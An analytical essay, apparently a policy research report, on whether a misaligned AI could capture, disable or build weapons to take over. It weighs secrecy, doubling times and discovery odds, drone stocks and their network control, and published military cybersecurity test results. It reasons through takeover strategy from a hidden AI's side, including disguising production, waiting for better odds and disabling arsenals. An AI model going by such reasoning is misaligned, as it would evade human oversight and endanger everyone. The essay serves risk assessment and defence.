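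*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) separates production that people organize from production by robots, and notes that its baseline data constrain only the first. Its model also subtracts robots that wear out. If each robot adds *r* robots a year and robots retire at a rate *δ*, the stock doubles in ln 2/(*r* − *δ*) years, provided both rates stay constant. With *r* = 1 and no retirement, the doubling time is about eight months. With *r* = 1 and *δ* = 0.5, it is almost 17 months.

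For an AI working in secret, the doubling time would probably be longer than the models suggest. Binder's estimate describes an economy that can use every mine and power plant it needs, and people would notice an AI building such an economy. An AI acting soon, with today's robots and no public support, could therefore save years by capturing machines. The argument that an AI would not need captured machines is much stronger if it can build its own very quickly or needs only a small stock.

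### Secrecy, dependence and reliability

Building slowly carries the same risk of discovery as waiting. At the one-in-five yearly chance of discovery used earlier, an AI would have about a 13 percent chance of staying hidden for nine years, compared with 85 percent for nine months. Seizing weapons could be much quicker, but officers would soon notice that their forces had stopped obeying.

An AI could disguise its own weapons production as ordinary business. Karnofsky points out that authorities would struggle to detect an AI headquarters that officially belonged to people. The AI might also need little space, since MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. A builder might therefore be able to make them quickly and in secret. These drones are a possible future technology, and an AI that still had to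 invent them would need time and a place to test them.

An AI depends on people until robots can do their work, however it gets its machines. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes "self-sufficient AI", which has mines, factories, chip plants and robots that can maintain themselves and expand without human labor. An AI that killed most people before reaching this point would risk losing the power plants and repair crews that keep it running. That risk limits what it could do with engineered disease as well as with weapons.

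Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have little use for people. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they argue that people would only slow it down when it built a power plant, much as a human partner now makes a chess program play worse. This seems plausible once robots can do the physical work, but it does not explain how the AI would get the robots.

Shulman suggests that an AI could become independent with much less than a whole economy, perhaps with only a remote "seed" facility that has enough equipment to make better tools and gradually rebuild industry. He calls this a very extreme technological demand, because making chips currently takes huge supply chains. A captured arsenal would not meet that demand, since missiles and drones cannot mine metal or make chips. Building industry from scratch is harder at the start, but it could eventually free the AI from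 needing people.

An AI could also design its own machines to obey only it. That would satisfy two of the four conditions, whereas captured weapons might contain safeguards the AI did not know about. But armed forces have tested their weapons and often used them in war. New designs could fail in their first battle, and an AI in hiding would find it hard to test them realistically.

### Weapons aimed at the AI

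People who think arsenals matter reply that even if an AI had no use for an arsenal, people could use it against the AI. Shulman notes that governments could destroy an AI's servers until it either had a base that could survive without people or controlled human society. An AI might therefore gain more from disabling missiles and bombers than from using them. He imagines cyber attacks that disable the forces of countries not allied with the AI. Karnofsky similarly mentions AIs infiltrating computer systems until they can "disable or control" most other people's equipment.

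Disabling a weapon should usually be easier than capturing it. A captured weapon gives the AI power only if it meets all four conditions. To disable a weapon, the AI would only have to make it useless to its owners when they need it, and would not have to aim it, keep it supplied or move it within range of a target.

But the AI would have to disable an arsenal thoroughly. If it ran in a single data center, a few working aircraft might be enough to destroy it. An AI with copies in many places could miss more weapons and still survive, though it would need to protect enough computers and power supplies to keep operating.

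The effect would also have to last until the AI could defend itself, because the owners would start repairs at once. If the AI had 10,000 robots and needed to build 5 million, it would have to keep the arsenal out of action for nine months if its stock doubled every month, or for nine years if it doubled every year. Armed forces might take months to recover from a severe attack, but they are unlikely to stay helpless for nine years. An AI that could build only slowly would have to deter an attack in some other way or take the weapons for itself.

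## The case that seizure would fail and that strong forces protect

An AI that could build machines only slowly might have to take weapons from armed forces, which have long experience of guarding them. Some defense researchers doubt that it could, because they think arsenals are too divided, too isolated and too dependent on people for any one attacker to control. Others argue that states should want strong automated forces, partly because states with weak ones could not prevent the worst uses of military AI.

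### Armies that change slowly

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he said he thinks states are competing to adopt military AI and work out how to use it, not to outspend each other, since AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the US defense budget. Tens of thousands of drones fly over the front in Ukraine, but people pilot most of them remotely and the drones do not cooperate with each other. Scharre expects self-coordinating swarms over the next several decades. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, he pictured armed forces combining AI, drones and robots 15 to 30 years from now.

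In the Center for a New American Security essay *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre blames the delay on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change. He told Rodriguez that armed forces are also cautious because they never really know what will work until they fight a war.

A slow pace would be bad for an AI waiting for an automated army. If its yearly chance of discovery were one in five, as assumed earlier, it would have about a 1 percent chance of staying hidden for 20 years.

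Armies can also withdraw automated weapons they no longer trust. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. People supervised it both times but did not understand what it was doing. After the second incident, the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. A misaligned AI that made one visible mistake might lose its weapons in the same way, although a careful AI would try to avoid such a mistake.

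Scharre expects competition to push armed forces toward machines that act too fast for anyone to supervise, and he does not conclude that people will keep control. He also describes AI "scheming", in which a system secretly works against its users, as a new kind of insider threat that militaries will need new ways to detect. Some of the change may come sooner than he expects, given the Pentagon's plans for a drone command and mass purchases of attack drones, though buying drones is easier than reorganizing an army around software that commands them.

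### Limits on what an AI could do

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon, who also sees a problem in defining superintelligence, compares much of the debate about it to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if an AI can do anything physics allows, no defense is possible and there is nothing to discuss. He therefore asks what even a superintelligence could not do.

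A misaligned AI could not predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private. It could not forecast events that depend on too many hidden interactions, such as whether a particular war will break out in a given year. It also could not easily make large organizations act on its ideas. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree and who know things that others do not.

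Fearon uses these limits to argue that AI will not undo nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole plan. If each of 1,000 steps had a 99.9 percent chance of working, all of them would work only 37 percent of the time. The defender could lower the attacker's odds further with decoys. In case an attacker tried to take over the nuclear command network instead, Fearon proposes air-gapping it (physically separating it from outside networks) more thoroughly than states do now.

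Fearon writes about a state using AI against another state, but part of his argument also applies to an AI acting for itself. North Korea has about 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. For the same reason, an AI that captured one country's tanks and drones would find it very hard to conquer the other nuclear powers. He also expects better surveillance and targeting to favor defenders in conventional war, because attackers must expose themselves to cross ground.

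But deterrence might work less well against an AI than against a government. Nuclear weapons deter by threatening an enemy's population. If an AI did not care about people, threatening a city would deter it only if it needed the power plants, computers or workers there. Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can win even if it is weaker. An AI that expected people to delete it might accept a very large risk. It might also try a plan with a 37 percent chance of success, though few governments would try such a plan.

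Fearon's defenses also depend on the people who run them. He admits he does not know what anyone could do about an AI able to brainwash or blackmail national leaders or the staff of a nuclear command system. Disconnecting a network from outside systems would not help much if the military had already installed the AI on it.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, sets aside the possibility that an AI could take over military forces on a large scale and start wars by itself, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term. In calling it avoidable, he assumes that governments will choose to avoid it, but the case for a dangerous buildup depends on the claim that rivalry will stop them. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

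### RAND's search for a path to extinction

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a project he proposed at the RAND Corporation, a research organization with a long history in nuclear strategy. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to determine in detail how an AI could kill everyone. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they looked for a scenario that would disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

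The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and changes to the climate. Its 2025 report, summarized in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, considers three ways an AI could bring about a nuclear war. A government could give the AI a part in launch decisions, the AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or it could gain unauthorized control. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Vermeer explains that even if an AI launched all 12,000 or more of the world's warheads, some people would probably survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

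Vermeer assumes for the sake of argument that an AI has seized the weapons and asks what the explosions would do, so this finding does not show that an AI would fail to seize them.

The team could not rule out extinction through disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the species could eventually recover from a few thousand. Vermeer thinks a combination of pathogens could probably come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team also concluded that huge quantities of unusually powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, though it was unclear what an AI would contribute. Neither route requires capturing an arsenal, but the team notes that an attacker could combine methods, so nuclear weapons might still add to the danger.

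The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to humanity's survival, objects that the study is wrong to use extinction as its threshold. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that an AI could take control long before it could kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population. After taking control, an AI would have as much time as it wanted to do anything else.

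The objection is right that takeover needs far fewer deaths than extinction, but the Rotterdam example leaves out much of what made the surrender possible. Germany already had an army in the Netherlands and people who could govern the country afterward, while an AI that captured a bomber fleet would have neither. RAND's own report treats deception of leaders and unauthorized control of nuclear systems as serious risks, though it does not expect either to cause extinction.

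### Strong forces as protection

Hill and Gerras (2024), professors at the US Army War College, argue that the United States should lead in building "empowered military AI", systems that make lethal decisions by themselves. They find the prospect frightening but note that moral objections have rarely stopped anyone from developing a terrible weapon. They also think Russia and China have strong motives to build such systems. Both have shrinking working-age populations and fear falling behind the United States, and authoritarian rulers would like to depend less on soldiers who might turn against them.

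Hill and Gerras think the worst outcome would be a world where such systems had spread widely with no safety controls. They want the United States to work with allies and adversaries on arms control and technical countermeasures, and they believe it can lead that effort only if it has powerful systems of its own. Strong forces would therefore protect people mainly by giving a government bargaining power. Hill and Gerras do not argue that American machines would defeat a misaligned AI in battle.

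Their proposal also weakens one of the main reasons to think seizure would fail, which is that human crews might refuse an AI's orders. They expect future wars to move too fast for a person to approve each decision. If they are right, those crews will gradually disappear. A ruler who replaces disloyal soldiers with machines removes the same obstacle on purpose.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang also favor military adoption. They urge states to secure a supply of drones that does not depend on Chinese parts, and to use AI in command systems and cyber attack. They warn that inventing a weapon is not enough. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany made better use of it in the Second.

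One proposal would let machines handle many smaller engagements but require explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks. This could stop a minor AI error from growing into a war. But the proposal acknowledges that under time pressure, approval might shrink to a reflex of clicking "accept, accept, accept". The safeguard would be weaker still against a misaligned AI that had prepared the information the officers relied on.

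Hendrycks and colleagues mostly justify automation by the need to keep up with other states. Their more direct protection against a misaligned AI is sabotage. A state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state, so rivals have reason to disable a project that looks dangerous, by cyber attack or, in the extreme case, by striking its data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It could protect people only while governments knew where the AI was running and still controlled the means of attack. Those means need not be autonomous, since missiles with human crews could destroy a data center and would be harder for the AI to disable or redirect.

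An AI might also hide among systems that people depend on too much to destroy. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise in which participants played the senior officials who advise an American president on national security. The AI in RAND's scenario controls robots and drones, as well as the systems that operate critical infrastructure such as water and power. A stronger army would help against the drones, but it would help less if shutting the AI out meant cutting off a city's water.

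The forces most useful against a misaligned AI are those it could not capture along with the rest. An AI that took over the American military would still face China's, unless the AIs on both sides cooperated as they do in *AI 2027*. Within one country, forces with human crews and separate command systems offer similar protection. A single network that connects every service makes a military more effective against other militaries, but gives an attacker more to gain from capturing that network.

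### Multiplying the conditions

Seizure looks unlikely partly because so many things would have to go right. Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it met all four of their conditions. It would have to aim at extinction, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep going without people to maintain it.

The same reasoning applies to captured weapons, which must obey the AI, stay out of their owners' control, keep working and reach what matters. Suppose that each condition holds with probability 0.6 and that they are independent, so that meeting one makes the others neither more nor less likely. The chance that all four hold is then

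0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13.

An attempt would fail about seven times out of eight, even though each condition is more likely than not to hold.

The conditions are probably not independent, though. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the abilities that AI would have to improve before it could cause humanity to lose control: long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. An AI much better at all of these would meet every condition more easily. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI is very capable, and that each condition holds with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.3 if it is not. The average for each condition is still 0.6, but the chance that all four hold rises to 33 percent.

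Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. For example, a drone that ignores its owners' jamming may also ignore new orders from the AI. Where such conflicts are strong, the chance of meeting all four conditions could be below 13 percent.

An AI could also choose among arsenals. If each had an independent 13 percent chance of being vulnerable, the chance that at least one was vulnerable would be about 50 percent with five arsenals and about 75 percent with ten. To benefit, the AI would have to work out in advance which arsenal was vulnerable, because a failed attempt would alert the operators of the others. The easiest arsenal to take might also be too small or too remote to matter. But if arsenals shared software, one successful attack could capture several. RAND researchers raise the possibility that a single software update could put millions of robots under a hostile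 AI's control, though they think that good existing security practices could reduce the danger.

Finally, the AI could wait for the conditions to improve. The table shows how this might work if the chance of meeting each condition rises as states automate their forces, while people have a one-in-five chance of discovering the AI each year.

| Years of waiting | Chance of meeting each condition | Chance of meeting all four | Chance of staying hidden | Overall chance of success |
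|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 13% | 100% | 13% |
| 3 | 80% | 41% | 51% | 21% |
| 10 | 90% | 66% | 11% | 7% |

In this example, the AI does better by waiting three years than by acting at once, but worse by waiting ten. Waiting another year helps only if the chance of meeting each condition grows by about 6 percent in that year, for instance from 60 to just over 63 percent. A rapid buildup could easily raise the chances that fast. If the buildup takes decades, as Scharre expects, they would probably rise too slowly for waiting to help.

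These probabilities are invented, and small changes to them produce very different results, so the fact that seizure would take many steps is not enough by itself to show that it would fail. Better estimates have to come from facts about real weapons and the people who run them.

### Where the three positions part

Large networked arsenals with weak defenses would support the view that states are building the means of takeover. Weapons that soon stopped working would make capture less useful and strengthen the case that an AI should build its own machines or do without them. Isolated networks and human crews would favor the view that seizure would fail. The disagreement comes down mainly to these questions:

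- How many weapons take orders over a network, and how many need a person at each one?
- How well can weapons and defense networks resist intrusion?
- Do many weapons share software, so that one flaw or one malicious update could affect them all?
- Would the safeguards on nuclear weapons stop an AI?
- How long would captured weapons keep working without their owners' fuel, spare parts and repair crews?
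- Could an AI redirect the factories that make drones and munitions?
- Could a protected military site shelter an AI from people trying to shut it down?
- Could an AI get what it wanted by threatening to use the weapons it had captured?

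## How many weapons there are that an AI could command

Governments announce large numbers for their drone programs, but these may refer to weapons they hope to buy, have ordered or have received. In wartime, many of the weapons counted have already been used. An AI could capture only weapons that have been delivered and not yet used. Of those, a distant AI could use only the commandable stock, the part of an arsenal that takes orders over a network and doesn't need a person at each weapon.

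### What the United States has bought

The Pentagon announced the Replicator Initiative in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap, expendable drones to counter China. The program struggled to meet its fielding targets, according to DroneXL (2026). Defense One (2026) reports that progress stalled and that the Pentagon dissolved the program into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, in late 2025.

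The new group received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, part of a $75 billion request for drones and drone defenses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) shows that only $1 billion of that $54.6 billion was in the regular budget request. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a separate process for passing budget bills. By September, Congress had enacted neither sum.

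Congress now looks unlikely to provide most of the money. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). In November, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that the $350 billion package was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*). In *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee offers $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the group. The Pentagon might make up some of the difference itself. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, has suggested giving up some expensive weapons to buy low-cost autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

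Even the full $53.6 billion would be a poor guide to the number of weapons. It also covers operations, training and maintenance, according to Task & Purpose. A Pentagon official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) said it makes sense to give the group research and development money, which can buy equipment but does not usually buy large lots of one item.

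The Drone Dominance Program's weapons are easier to count because it mainly buys small one-way attack drones. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes four rounds of competition, called gauntlets. The Pentagon planned to order 30,000 drones at $5,000 each in the first round, rising to 150,000 at $2,300 each in the last. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that the first round led to orders for about 30,000 drones and that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 more after the second.

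Deliveries are well behind schedule. Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that the program's own tracker listed 22,320 drones ordered and 13,440 delivered on August 25. Only three of the eleven companies had delivered their full orders, and some delivered drones were still awaiting inspection. Roblin attributes the delays to a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that American law allows the military to buy. The delivered drones were less than 5 percent of the 300,000 in the Army's headline.

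A count of deliveries can also overstate how many weapons an AI could attack with. In November, the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 systems to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. More than 24,000 of them were defenses against drones, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). An AI might use these to protect a site it held, but it could not attack a city with them. The delivery also included about 1,300 long-range attack drones and 100 uncrewed boats and submarines.

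The Pentagon plans to buy vast numbers of cheap drones and far fewer capable, expensive ones (Klare, 2025, *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement*). Its 2027 request for large uncrewed aircraft includes $2.58 billion for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters, but the Congressional Research Service lists no quantity for them. It does list three MQ-25 Stingrays, which fly from aircraft carriers, and five aircraft in the budget line that covers the MQ-9 Reaper. The 2027 request also includes 85 F-35 fighters, each of which needs a pilot.

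### Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine already makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, according to *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026), an essay calling for a much larger Western buildup. At that rate, Ukraine would take about a day to use all the drones that the Drone Dominance Program had delivered by late August. President Volodymyr Zelensky expects Ukraine to make ten million drones in 2026, or about 27,000 a day.

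Most of these drones do not last long. The number on hand is roughly the number used each day multiplied by the days between manufacture and use. If that interval were 30 days, to take an illustrative figure, Ukraine would have 300,000 to 600,000 drones at any moment, spread among factories, trucks, depots and front-line units. Ferguson reports more than 800,000 successful Ukrainian drone strikes in 2025, but the one-way drones used in those strikes were destroyed, so nobody could capture them.

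Russia's output is harder to determine. Roblin says that Ukraine and Russia build many millions of small attack drones a year, using cheap Chinese parts.

Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026. That figure includes civilian drones, so it does not show how many the Chinese military has ordered or owns. Chinese companies' drone displays may be more relevant, because a central system commands the whole fleet. Some displays have used more than 30,000 coordinated drones, and Ferguson thinks China leads the world in swarm-control software. However, display drones carry no weapons, and nobody is trying to jam them.

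### Why a distant AI could not command most of these drones

Most small attack drones are first-person-view drones. The pilot steers with a hand controller while wearing goggles that show the video from the drone's camera. The control signal travels from the pilot's equipment to the drone either a short distance by radio, sometimes through a relay, or through a thin fiber-optic cable that the drone unwinds as it flies. A drone on a cable has no radio signal to jam.

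Neither kind of link has to connect to a wider network. To fly these drones, a distant AI would have to gain access to each drone's controller separately. A million of them in a depot would therefore be of little use to an AI that had no pilots, though they would be a large arsenal for an army that had enough.

An AI inside a command system could try to use drone pilots by sending them false targets. This might work for a while against an enemy's positions, where one target looks much like another. It would work less well against the pilots' own government, because the pilots can see where their drones are going.

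Distance protects larger drones much less from being commanded by an AI. Crews fly the Reaper over satellite links from ground stations that may be on another continent, so its orders already cross a network. If armies move the pilots of small drones far from the front and connect them in a similar way, an AI could command those drones too.

The table applies this distinction to the published figures.

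| Weapons | Number | Status | How they take orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance attack drones | 13,440 | Delivered by late August 2026 | A pilot flies each one |
| Long-range attack drones at US Central Command | About 1,300 | Delivered in 2026 | Crews usually load a route before launch |
| US Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Not listed | Money requested | On-board software, with directions from people |
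| Ukrainian drones | 10,000–20,000 a day | Made and used up | Mostly pilots, with growing help from software |
| Chinese drones | 8–15 million a year | Expected output, including civilian drones | Mostly their owners |

Among the weapons that have been counted and delivered, the long-range attack drones are the best candidates for weapons an AI could command, and there are not many of them. Even a small number can be dangerous, because they fly much farther than the others and an army can move them around. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) describes one that took off from a warship's deck. Soldiers or sailors still have to prepare and launch them, as they do with cruise missiles, which have steered themselves to their targets for decades.

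### When the drone chooses the target

A drone doesn't need a pilot if its own computer can find and attack a target. There is some evidence that drones have already killed people this way.

In a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024, ten drones struck a field and killed at least two soldiers, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI identified the targets within an area people had selected: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Drone makers have a commercial interest in such claims, and a test with ten drones does not show that an army can do this routinely.

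The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is stronger because investigators had the wreckage. In July 2026, a small Russian drone hit a gas station and killed three civilians. Its operators had programmed it to attack propane tanks, Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering there. Ukrainian investigators and outside experts found a commercial Nvidia chip that ran its AI. The drone had no parts for remote piloting, according to Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026). People sent it to the area, and the AI reportedly picked its target.

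This drone seems to meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon, since it selected its target after people activated it. It also seems to contradict Bondar and Mande's view that no one has fielded a drone that does the whole job by itself, unless they would exclude it as an experiment. We can't tell from either case how many such drones exist.

Nobody can redirect a drone that has no communications link after it takes off, so an AI would have to give its orders earlier, through the computer that loads the target type and search area or through the training of the software that recognizes targets. But an AI that controlled the loading computer could give a thousand drones the same instruction at once, whereas piloted drones would each need a pilot.

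Ferguson expects cheap chips to put AI into every drone. He also argues that no human organization could manage hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, so large drone forces will depend on AI models running in data centers. If he is right, it could become possible for an AI to command nearly the whole stock before launch, even as less of it can be commanded in flight. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command also points toward central control, but it still needs approval from Congress (Weeks 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). So far, the Pentagon has mostly centralized management rather than control of the weapons. *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gives one official oversight of the autonomy group and the counter-drone task force, but it does not connect their weapons to one network.

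### Stocks in 2030 and 2035

The American purchase targets end in 2027 and Zelensky's forecast covers only 2026, so estimates for later years need assumptions. If an army buys *P* drones a year, each stays usable for *L* years, and a share *n* takes orders over a network, then once it has been buying for at least *L* years its commandable stock is

*C* = *P* × *L* × *n*.

The table gives illustrative figures for small American attack drones, assuming no war uses them up. In the low case, the Pentagon buys 60,000 a year, the size of the second gauntlet's order, and each drone lasts two years. In the high case, it acquires the planned 200,000 by the end of 2027, then places an order the size of the last gauntlet's every six months, and each drone lasts five years. The shelf lives and networked shares are guesses.

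| Case | Bought each year | Total stock | Networked share | Commandable stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 2030 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 5% | 6,000 |
| Low, 2035 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 10% | 12,000 |
| High, 2030 | 300,000 | 1.1 million | 25% | 275,000 |
| High, 2035 | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 75% | 1.1 million |

The high case for 2035 is about 94 times the low one. Larger purchases account for a factor of 5, longer shelf life for 2.5, and the networked share for 7.5. Under these assumptions, how an army controls its drones affects the estimate more than how many it buys.

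The total could exceed the high case, because a tenth of the $53.6 billion request would buy about 2.3 million drones a year at $2,300 each. But drones could have a shorter useful life than either case assumes, since Ferguson says Ukrainian designs now change within weeks. An army that expects its drones to become obsolete that quickly has good reason to keep factories ready rather than stockpile.

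### How many would be enough

As a rule of thumb, military planners often estimate that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 people. At that ratio, a capital of 3 million people would need 60,000, and a country of 40 million, Ferguson's figure for Ukraine, would need 800,000. The United States would need almost 7 million.

The high case for 2035 exceeds 800,000, but a one-way attack drone is a poor substitute for a soldier. It cannot search a building, guard a power plant or arrest anyone, and it can be used only once. At Ukraine's rate of use, 275,000 drones would last two to four weeks, and 1.1 million about two to four months.

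The war in Ukraine also suggests how much an army can withstand. Ferguson reports that Ukraine hit 180,000 Russian military targets in May 2026 and that Russia is losing 35,000 soldiers a month. Russia was still fighting despite these losses. An AI that used its drones against a whole country might therefore do terrible damage without gaining control, although a government taken by surprise would be less prepared than an army that has faced drones for years.

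Machines that could stay in place and do a soldier's work are much rarer. Even if all of the roughly 16,000 humanoid robots made in 2025 were as useful as soldiers, they would be too few, by the same rule, to hold a city of one million.

Seizing a capital could take far fewer weapons than holding it, since plotters have carried out coups with a few battalions when no one else intervened. Ukraine's figures for May imply that it used roughly two to three drones for each target it hit. At a similar rate, the 6,000 drones in the low case for 2030 could hit 2,000 or more targets, which might be enough to stop a government from functioning for a day.

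But the drones would have to be close by. In the second gauntlet, all 11 models the Pentagon tested at long range flew 15 kilometers, while in the first only 24 percent of drones reached 10. An AI planning to seize a capital with drones like these could use only those that were within about 15 kilometers of the city and were charged, armed and ready to launch. In peacetime, few armies have a reason to keep thousands of attack drones armed and ready to launch so close to their own government, though fear of a surprise attack on the capital could give them one.

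## How secure weapons and defense networks are against intrusion

Connecting a drone or missile to a network lets its owners command it remotely, and may let an intruder do the same. Governments keep most of what they know about this danger secret, but American auditors and testers have published enough to show how weapons have performed when friendly hackers attacked them.

### What testers found before 2018

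The fullest public account of how secure U.S. weapons are against intrusion is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO read reports of tests that the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 and interviewed officials from nine weapons programs. The testers had found weaknesses that could ruin a mission in nearly all the major weapons they tested.

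The testers mostly imitated attackers of low or moderate skill, and they often succeeded quickly. Two people got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see and change what was on their screens. A third made a message pop up telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Some systems did better. One was secure against remote attackers, but not against people who could get close to it or were authorized to use it.

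Many of the testers also went undetected. One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing, and another was missed even though it was deliberately noisy. When testers rebooted one system, its operators did not suspect an attack because it often crashed. On another, the alarm correctly detected the testers, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it.

Program offices did not always act on testers' findings. One had fixed only 1 of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test, and the next testers used the same weaknesses to take control. Officials blamed a contractor's error. Many program officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. Others called the tests unrealistic because the testers knew more about the system than an enemy would. Test organizations replied that an enemy could spend months or years on an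 attack, while most tests lasted days or weeks. One team had only 41 hours. The point about time would apply even more strongly to an AI that could work around the clock, although an AI outside the military would still have to obtain the design information.

The tests generally ignored specialized components, and rules kept some teams away from contractors' networks and classified networks, so some dangers were left out. But the results may make fielded weapons look worse than they are, because the systems tested were still in development and there was time to fix them. GAO did not name the systems, and it counts radios and satellites as weapon systems along with aircraft and missiles. A tester who took full control of a system therefore could not necessarily have fired a weapon.

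### Signs of improvement

According to GAO, the Pentagon paid little attention to the cybersecurity of its weapons until about 2014. In 2018, GAO thought it was too early to judge the Pentagon's new policies. The best later evidence comes from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated 6 of 12 systems as survivable, meaning they could keep doing their essential work under attack, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. The systems that fell short in 2025 did so mainly because of cyber weaknesses.

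Twelve systems are too few to establish a trend. If the true pass rate were still 30 percent, there would be about a 12 percent chance of six or more passing. The rating also covers more than hacking, so a system might pass or fail for unrelated reasons.

DOT&E also reports that the Pentagon's red teams, hackers who play the enemy in exercises, are finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. This is encouraging, but the office reported similar progress in fiscal 2018 and, according to MeriTalk, warned then that defenses were not improving faster than foreign attackers. In fiscal 2022, DOT&E found that years of assessments supported the assumption that adversaries had already breached the Pentagon's networks. The next year, it reported that relatively simple cyberattacks using radio signals had critically disrupted missions.

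The red teams may have struggled partly because of their own limits, since DOT&E says they need more resources and better tools. A red team that falls behind real attackers will find networks harder to enter even if the networks are no safer from those attackers.

Navy ships reported more of the red teams' attacks in 2025, which DOT&E credits to cyber defense teams on board and to responses planned in advance. DOT&E also examined the Joint Fires Network, which helps American forces share targets, and reported possible weaknesses early enough for developers to start fixing them. But the military is moving many missions onto shared computing services, so a successful intrusion could affect several missions at once.

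As one remedy, the Pentagon is adopting "zero trust", a design that assumes intruders are already inside a network and keeps checking users and devices. DOT&E found in 2022 that even partial use could help forces keep working through an attack. Adoption is uneven. GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that 4 of 24 programs had no plan to meet the 2027 deadline, though these were business systems rather than weapons.

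### Old aircraft and slow repairs

The US Air Force plans to fly its B-52H bombers, whose design dates from the 1950s, through the 2050s. It is giving them new radars and engines, which come with new software. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that both upgrade programs plan to run two key cybersecurity tests only after production starts. Pentagon guidance at the time recommended running these tests during development, because later there is less time and money to fix the problems they find.

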